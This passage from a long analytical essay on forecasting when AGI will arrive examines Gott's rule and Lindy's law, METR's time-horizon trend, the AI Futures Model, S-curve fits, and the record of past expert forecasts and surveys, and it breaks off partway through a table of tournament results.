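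The framework also gives every trial the same chance of success, although AGI was very unlikely to arrive in 1957. Davidson tried models in which researchers must complete several steps first. After a few decades of effort, these models' estimates were within a factor of about two of the simpler model's, because none of them assumed how many steps were left. Knowing that number would change the estimate a great deal. If researchers had been working on each step since 1956 and the steps were independent, Laplace's rule would give a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 with one step left in 2020, 4% with two and 0.8% with three.

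### Lindy's law and Gott's rule

Lindy's law, on which a process of unknown lifespan should last about as long again as it has already lasted, also needs nothing except an age. The astrophysicist Richard Gott gave it a precise form. Suppose that someone observes a process at a random moment in its life. The fraction f of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the process is T years old, its whole life is T/f, so it will last more than t further years if f is less than T/(T + t). Therefore

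P(lasts more than t further years) = T/(T + t)

This is the formula Sevilla and Erdil derived from Laplace's rule. A process that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting at least another T years, a 25% chance of ending within T/3 years and a 25% chance of lasting more than another 3T years.

Gott thought of the rule while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, as Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. The Wall was then eight years old, so under the rule it had a 29% chance of standing for at least 20 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

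Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI twice in May 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he responds to the argument that AI progress must soon level off because no exponential growth lasts for ever. He asks readers to imagine two geysers, knowing only that one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. Gott's formula gives the first about a one in 900 million chance of erupting in the next hour and the second an 86% chance.

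Alexander dates the rapid improvement of AI through scaling from 2019, so by 2026 it had lasted seven years. The chance that it ends within the next two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, and it has an even chance of lasting until at least 2033. Alexander offers this as a default for people who don't trust any detailed model of AI progress.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also applies this method to the view that AGI needs a new paradigm. The transformer, the design behind language models, was nine years old at the time, so the median wait for another advance of that size is nine years. There is a 25% chance that it comes within three years, since 3/(9 + 3) is 25%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

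Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs such an advance should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. But the next large advance may not be the one AGI needs. The transformer was a large advance, and the people Alexander is answering think it won't lead to AGI. If half of all such advances would be enough, the chance that a suitable one comes within three years is about 12%.

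Alexander also calls Lindy's law a "useful upper bound", because growth in the number of AI researchers should shorten the wait. It isn't a strict upper bound, since Gott's formula leaves a 25% chance that the next advance as large as the transformer takes more than 27 years.

### What to measure the age of

The formula gives very different waits depending on what the forecaster decides to date:

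| What has not happened | Since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 1956 | 23 years | 70 years |
| An advance as large as deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| An advance as large as the transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| An advance as large as step-by-step reasoning | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |

All three advances are on Alexander's list of landmarks. People can identify landmarks only in hindsight, so a forecaster can make the estimated wait shorter or longer by choosing which advances to list. In 2009, the most recent landmark on Alexander's list was the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. Under the rule, the next landmark would have had about a 2% chance of arriving within a year, and modern deep learning arrived in 2010. If the list had included convolutional networks, which researchers had trained by 1989, the chance would have been about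 5%.

Trends have the same problem. Alexander describes how forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, but solar power kept growing. The airspeed record, however, stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. Neither example helps establish how often trends continue past their present age, because that would require choosing the trends before knowing how they turned out.

### The average wait

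In Gott's formula, the median remaining time equals the present age, though people often state Lindy's law as a claim about the average. The formula can't give an expected date for AGI because the mean wait is infinite. The probability of longer waits falls too slowly for the average to settle on a finite value. If a forecaster counts any wait longer than 1,000 years as exactly 1,000, the average is about 190 years. With a limit of a million years, it is about 670 years, and it keeps growing as the limit rises.

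*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses a version in which the expected remaining time is finite and proportional to the age. If the two are equal, the probability of lasting t more years becomes (T/(T + t))². More generally the exponent can be any positive number v, and it plays the same role as Davidson's virtual successes. For a seven-year-old trend, the choice changes Alexander's result considerably:

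| Exponent v | Chance that the trend ends within 2 years | Median remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 21 years |
| 1 (Gott's formula) | 22% | 7 years |
| 2 (mean equal to the age) | 40% | 2.9 years |

Distributions with such long tails, known as Pareto distributions, also give substantial probability to short waits. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used one to forecast when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains before AGI. They compared this point to an aeroplane starting to taxi rather than taking off. MIRI noted in *New Paper*, its announcement of their work, that such a distribution favours short-term strategies more than a normal distribution with the same median.

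### Observing at a random moment

The physicist Carlton Caves rejects Gott's derivation in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that an observer may have no reason to think the moment of observation is special, but denies that this justifies a prediction about an individual thing whose age the observer knows. The observer can treat the moment as equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime before learning its age, but afterward also has to consider how long things of that kind usually last.

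Gott's formula gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, which is absurd because we know how long people live. Davidson gives an example where the formula's estimate is too short: a building that has stood for a month should be expected to last much longer than one more month, because most buildings do. The formula works better for something that has already lasted far longer than anyone expected, since its age is then the main evidence about its lifespan.

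For AI, the moment of observation isn't random either. People ask how long the scaling trend will last because it has already produced impressive results, and they would have had little reason to ask in its first year. They may also ask about AGI more often when it seems close. If so, they typically ask late in the search, and Gott's formula overestimates the remaining wait.

### Whether failure so far is evidence

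Seventy years without AGI count against some hypotheses about how hard it is to reach. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in any year, the probability of 70 failures in a row would be 0.06%. With an annual chance of 1% it would be 49%, and with 0.1% it would be 93%. The failures therefore almost rule out the 10% hypothesis, but they only roughly halve the odds of the 1% hypothesis against the 0.1% one.

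For the same reason, failure so far can't justify great confidence that AGI is far away. With Davidson's central value, 70 years of failure reduce the chance for the next year from 1/300 to 1/370. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses this to answer people who ask why the future should be different after decades of trying. The effort is still young, so the next few decades will contain a large part of all the work done on AGI up to that point.

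Even this modest evidence depends on the early attempts having had some chance of success. Davidson considers the hypothesis that nobody could develop AGI with less than about 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks and find its faults. On that view, every project before computers were powerful enough was certain to fail, so those failures are no evidence of how long the rest of the search will take. Choosing the year from which to count failures therefore requires the kind of judgement about what AGI needs that these methods were supposed to avoid.

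The sceptic's fourth premise is too strong, because the length of the search is some evidence of its difficulty. But that evidence sets no upper or lower bound on the time needed, and the estimates it supports depend mostly on the choice of reference class.

### Whether there is a neutral default

Both sides of the dispute sometimes treat one answer as correct until someone disproves it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander asks why people who treat AI as a black box don't use Lindy's law by default. In the comments on his other essay at Astral Codex Ten, one sceptic asked believers in AGI to explain why their forecasts wouldn't fail like so many earlier predictions of new technology. Another reader replied that sceptics should have to explain why progress would stop at the present stage.

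Karnofsky compares several such defaults, each based on a different description of the same situation. If we pick a century at random from all of human history and an equally long future, the chance that it is the most important one is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. This makes an AI revolution in the 21st century look extremely unlikely. But this century is already unusual in other ways, such as its economic growth, and Davidson's framework gives AGI a 20% chance by 2100.

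A forecaster who spreads probability evenly must still decide what to spread it over. *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* points out that an even spread over probabilities differs from an even spread over odds or their logarithms. Laplace's seemingly neutral choice, an even spread over probabilities, implies 99% confidence, before any research has begun, that AGI has more than a 1% chance of arriving each year.

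Assuming AGI is far away until someone shows otherwise is no more neutral. In Davidson's framework, with one virtual success and a start in 1956, a forecaster who gives AGI a one in a thousand chance of arriving in the ten years after 2026 must assume a first-trial probability of about 1/10,000. This is equivalent to expecting in 1956 that the search would probably take around 10,000 years.

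## Extrapolating what AI systems can do

The sceptic's fifth premise is that trends in AI capabilities don't show where AGI lies on them. Forecasters who use these trends measure how fast AI is improving and ask when it will have improved enough, instead of trying to work out how large the search for AGI is. Similarly, a baker who can't count the untried recipes could measure how high each loaf rises. If the loaves gain a centimetre a month, and a good one would be three centimetres taller than the latest, the baker can expect a good one in about three months.

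A forecaster who extrapolates from past progress in AI doesn't need to know how many research attempts will fail, because past failures have already slowed the rate at which AI systems improved. But the forecast assumes that useful ideas will keep coming as often as before, and that a system with a higher benchmark score is more capable.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used trend of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it in four steps:

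1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. In the easiest, the AI picks out one type of file from a list of four, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours.
2. They timed skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it.
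3. They had each AI system attempt each task about eight times.
4. For each system, they fitted a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which p is 50%, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a system with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

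When METR first published this work in March 2025, the leading system had a horizon of about an hour. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and horizons had doubled about every seven months in between. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

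The trend seems to have sped up gradually. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. But some of this change comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates covered mostly the same models.

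### From 27 hours to a working year

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the wait for a horizon of T hours is

wait in months = 3.6 × log₂(T ÷ 27)

The table compares this with the older doubling time of seven months.

| Horizon required | Hours | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work | 167 | 9 months | 18 months |
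| A year of work | 2,000 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Three years of work | 6,000 | 28 months | 55 months |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 42 months | 81 months |

On the faster trend, systems would reach a horizon of one work-month around September 2027, one work-year in autumn 2028 and three work-years in spring 2029. Requiring a horizon ten times as long delays the predicted date by only about a year. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AGI needs a horizon of one year or a whole career would therefore predict dates 19 months apart.

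Errors in measuring the horizons matter little for the same reason. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 and move the dates by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

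Estimates for individual systems are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to test it properly. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an earlier set of estimates for leading systems depended on just 14 tasks. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was estimated at 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

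The exact threshold therefore matters little if AGI corresponds to some horizon on this scale and the trend continues that far. But if AGI needs an ability that the tasks don't require, systems could pass every threshold in the table without becoming AGI.

The time-horizon scale is also less regular than a straight line on a chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why tasks longer than those tested should follow the same pattern. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI has units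 of equal size, as degrees of temperature do. Without such units, it is unclear what it means for capability itself to grow exponentially, even if the horizon does.

### The AI Futures Model

A simple extrapolation assumes that horizons will keep doubling on schedule even if companies stop buying more computers. The first version of the AI Futures Model links them to effective compute instead:

1. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
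2. The model uses the past relationship between horizons and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute this requires.
3. It forecasts when the leading company will have that much, allowing for AI that speeds up the research.

As a rough illustration, suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the measured rate that Alexander used, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Extending the horizon from 27 hours to a work-year would then require about 83 times as much effective compute, which a company would have in 22 months. If effective compute grew by a factor of only 3.3 a year, reaching that horizon would take about 45 months.

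In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, and his median date moved a year and a half earlier. If the doubling time stays at four months, the cut in the required horizon saves only about six months, so it probably accounts for less than half of that shift.

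Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will be faster than the last, which can affect a forecast much more than the choice of threshold. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 36 months. The horizon would then be infinite, meaning that a system completes at least half of all tasks, however long they are.

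The 50% standard can also be too demanding. The people METR timed on its longer tasks succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%). *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring AI against human success rates at each task length, and estimates that AI will match people in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR puts little weight on those success rates because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

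In August, unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. A simplified version assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

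Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives a wait of 21 months, to May 2028. Requiring an uplift of 40 would add only about five months. The present uplift is a larger source of uncertainty:

| Present uplift | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | High end of a METR study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
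| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

METR thought its study understated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Uplift is still a better measure for this milestone than the horizon, since it describes the work an Automated Coder must take over. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But all three feed into the same model of how effective compute grows, so an error in that model would affect all of them.

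The model failed an early test in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Under even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

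They then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

If METR's estimate is right, the search for AGI has become much faster, which is a good reason to expect it sooner. But outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the search is faster, the forecasters can't tell from its speed how much searching is left, so they still have to assume what level of research ability would be enough.

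### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Growth that looks exponential can level off, tracing an S-shaped curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted such a curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems. They put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The S-curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential did, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair, because they fitted their curve directly to the time horizons, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, putting OpenAI's o3 at half its horizon, 55 minutes instead of 110, produces more than 250 times the squared error of putting GPT-2 at a hundred times its horizon, 200 seconds instead of two. The S-curve fit therefore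 depends almost entirely on the most recent systems, and barely tests whether the curve describes the earlier growth.

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning that companies began to train into models in 2024. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and they expected the second to do so in June 2026. Total capability would then level off unless researchers made another breakthrough of similar size. They said their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they acknowledged that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

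The next model's result soon contradicted the simple S-curve, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Since o3 came out seven weeks before the inflection point with a horizon of about 110 minutes, the ceiling must have been roughly three to four hours. In the month the paper appeared, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and even the bottom of the confidence interval was above the ceiling. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November also counts against the forecast that growth would slow after the middle of the year, though a defender could say that another breakthrough had occurred.

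This was a failure of one fitted curve, and growth could still level off later. Suppose a horizon h follows an S-curve with ceiling K:

h = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the inflection point and r is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. At any later time, it falls below that exponential by the fraction h/K. A system at 1% of the ceiling is therefore 1% below the exponential. That gap is too small to detect, because the confidence interval for a single system spans a factor of 12.

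With a horizon of 27 hours today, two very different futures are hard to tell apart:

- **A ceiling of 2,700 hours.** Today's systems are 1% below the exponential. They would still reach a work-year, about seven months later than on the exponential.
- **A ceiling of 100 hours.** Today's systems are 27% below the exponential, which is still within the measurement error. They would never reach a work-month.

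The growth rate is also evidence, because it falls below its early value by the same percentage as the curve falls below an exponential. With a ceiling of 100 hours, growth would already be 27% slower than it was early on. METR's measurements show that growth has sped up, so a ceiling that close looks unlikely. But a new source of improvement could hide the slowdown for a time, and the data provide almost no evidence about higher ceilings. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models to the results up to early 2026. All four matched the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

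The two-part model of Ge and colleagues is useful even though its forecast did badly. They proved that if capability is the product of many S-curves with staggered inflection points, it keeps growing rapidly until the last curve levels off. Each curve stands for a new technology, so growth continues only while researchers keep finding new ones. Extrapolating the trend therefore means predicting that they will keep making discoveries about as often as they did while the trend was forming. Alexander's default, Lindy's law, relies on the same assumption for a limited time.

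### Work that is hard to check

Software is easy to check automatically, so AI may improve faster on METR's tasks than on the rest of the work an AGI would have to do. Kwa and colleagues tested for this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Systems did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, however, so this comparison can't show how quickly AI improves on work that has no reliable score.

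METR's November report includes tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit the view that judgement lags behind coding, but a single round of tests doesn't show whether the gap is closing.

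In some kinds of work, a task's length may be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between the two in tests of video understanding, and that other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little in such areas because a system may fail at short tasks and succeed at long ones.

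Records from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap between tests and ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. By September 2026, the extrapolated horizon for 80% success was 26.7 hours. The central estimates for the companies' internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are shorter by factors of 133 and 177.

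Part of that difference comes from comparing the best systems anywhere with the ones these companies were using. When the same models were compared, the ratios were 33 and 41. Naam also inferred the test horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of using METR's direct measurements. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible.

If the ratio stayed at 33, AI systems would reach any given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on tests. Naam found that the ratio was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. If that continues, the dates in the table of thresholds are too early, and the error is larger for higher thresholds. Four months of data from one company can't establish such a trend, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled is evidence against it.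 Outsiders can't compare the two companies properly until Anthropic publishes similar data.

### Reliability

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. If the 2025 relationship between success and task length still holds, a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has much shorter horizons at higher standards:

| Success rate required | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
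| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure success rates of 95% or more with confidence, so the last two rows extend their curve beyond what they could test. They found that 80% horizons doubled about as quickly as 50% horizons. If that also holds at 99%, AI would still reach any given horizon at that reliability, but about 28 months later.

When a program can check the answer, a system can make up for low reliability by trying again. Five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts are far from independent. In 83% of cases, an AI either passed a task every time or failed it every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Many failures therefore seem to come from something the system can't do, so more attempts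 would often not help. Without an automatic check, someone also has to find out which attempt was right.

### Learning on the job

People get better at a job as they learn how a particular workplace runs. METR's tasks mostly leave out this improvement, because the people it timed knew the field but not the specific project. Kwa and colleagues examined the difference using a small set of real software problems from METR's own work. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve them as the software's maintainers did, and the AI systems' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times.

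By that comparison, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take an experienced colleague 1.5 to 5.4 hours. If this ratio stays constant, the trend would make up the difference in 8 to 15 months. But an employee's advantage may grow over years, while a system that can't retain what it learns stays a newcomer. In that case, no horizon measured against newcomers would show that AI could replace the employee.

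ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability over short periods, using unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while leading AI systems scored under 1%. A sceptic could reasonably have taken this as a sign that AI lacked some basic ability to learn.

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Scores on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, had risen similarly, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for Astra in November 2026.

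Scores would be unlikely to rise so quickly if the games had required an idea that takes decades to find. The rise is therefore evidence that a very low score doesn't prove success is far off, and some evidence that current methods can close gaps of this kind. This evidence is weaker than it appears from the scores, because developers can work on a famous test once it is public. Scores also depend heavily on the setup, as shown by Astra's 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

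A game is also far shorter than the time an employee needs to gain enough experience to outperform a newcomer. A closer test of learning on the job would keep an AI system in one unfamiliar workplace for months and measure how much its work improved.

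## What the record of past forecasts shows

People have published dates for human-level AI since 1950, and in recent years they have also forecast many smaller steps towards it. The accuracy of these forecasts is evidence of how well people can predict AI progress. If no observable evidence helped predict the pace of AI, forecasts of those smaller steps would be no more accurate than random guesses.

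### Dates that have already passed

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool 30% of questioners in five minutes of typed conversation. Computers reached that standard only in the 2020s. Herbert Simon, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), predicted that machines would be capable of any work a person can do within twenty years, by 1985. That year the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than anyone at every intellectual activity, before 2000. Marvin Minsky, in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Hans Moravec's date of 2010 has also passed.

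All five forecasts were too early. But because AGI doesn't exist yet, the same is true of every AGI forecast that has come due. A 1965 forecast that AGI would take two centuries may turn out to be just as wrong, but nobody can check it yet. Shane Legg's forecast from about 2000, which put AGI in the late 2020s, is only now coming due.

People also remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. In the 1970s Donald Michie polled computer scientists, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, and they far outnumbered the people who made famous failed predictions, yet few people quote them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) studies five well-known cases in detail, including the Dartmouth workshop and Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Such cases illustrate how a prediction can go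 wrong but don't measure how often predictions do.

### Ninety-five predictions

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute collected a larger sample of 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI comparable to humans. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which the probability reached 50% if the forecaster gave probabilities, and the median answer if the source was a group of experts. He had to use his judgement for phrases like "during this century".

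Armstrong and Sotala used past predictions to test two popular theories about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second theory, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of the expert predictions, 21 of 62 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions.

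If forecasters answer "twenty years" whenever anyone asks, their answer is equally probable whatever the true date, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about the date. The paper also gave a reason to expect this. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, but people who forecast AGI get no such feedback.

The comparison between experts and others came from a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. Both of the original paper's authors accept this. They used one column to identify experts, but it recorded how each forecaster had reached the date. The label "expert authority" in that column meant roughly that the forecast relied on an expert's intuition, without further argument. So Moravec, Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each counted as an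 expert for some predictions and a non-expert for others.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual occupations, using an edited version of the data:

| Forecasters | AI expected in 10–25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
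| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic. The table fits both explanations. All the groups except "everyone else" favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead, so the joke about twenty years still partly holds.

The sample is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* excludes 30 of the 95 predictions as unsuitable. The median date among the remaining 65 is still 2030, so about half of these forecasts have yet to come due.

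### Surveys of AI researchers

People choose whether to publish their predictions, so published ones may not represent what researchers think. Katja Grace has tried to avoid this problem by surveying researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the method. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered them payment, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to volunteer. About 15% of those contacted took part.

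The main question is when machines will be able to outperform people at every task. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the dates from the first two survey rounds, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the date from the third.

| Survey | Respondents | Year in which the chance reaches 50% | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
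| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date hardly moved, so the remaining wait, shown in the last column, shrank by about as many years as had passed. It would have stayed the same if researchers always thought AI was a fixed distance away. In the 2023 round the date moved 12 years earlier. That round drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, which may account for part of the change. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published the answers as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

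Wording can shift the median by ten to fifteen years, as much as the jump in 2023. To measure such effects, Grace's team randomly asks some respondents for the years by which the chance of arrival will reach certain percentages, and others for the chance of arrival by certain years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that getting one date from the answers also takes several judgement calls. Each respondent supplies only three points on a curve, so an analyst has to choose a formula for the rest of it and then a way to average thousands of curves.

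A bigger problem is that the answers are inconsistent. The 2023 median for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median in the table. Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap to slow adoption, but the survey asked when automation would be possible, not when it would happen, and machines that are better at every task could presumably do every job. The date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier in a single round, from 2164 to 2116, so respondents can't have held it very firmly.

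Mathematics provides a similar example. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. That is later than the date researchers gave a year earlier for machines that surpass people at everything, including mathematics. AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later, so the median was about 28 years too late.

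Grace sees little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. They are useful as a record of what researchers believed at the time. But such different answers to two nearly equivalent questions suggest that most respondents had not worked out a view of the date.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a more precise question in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, the median expert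 gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the forecast's probabilities by 80% to account for this gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an overall median of about 2057. This is almost thirty years after the dates Demis Hassabis gave in October.

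### Forecasts of the next few years

Forecasts of smaller steps come due sooner. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

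| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

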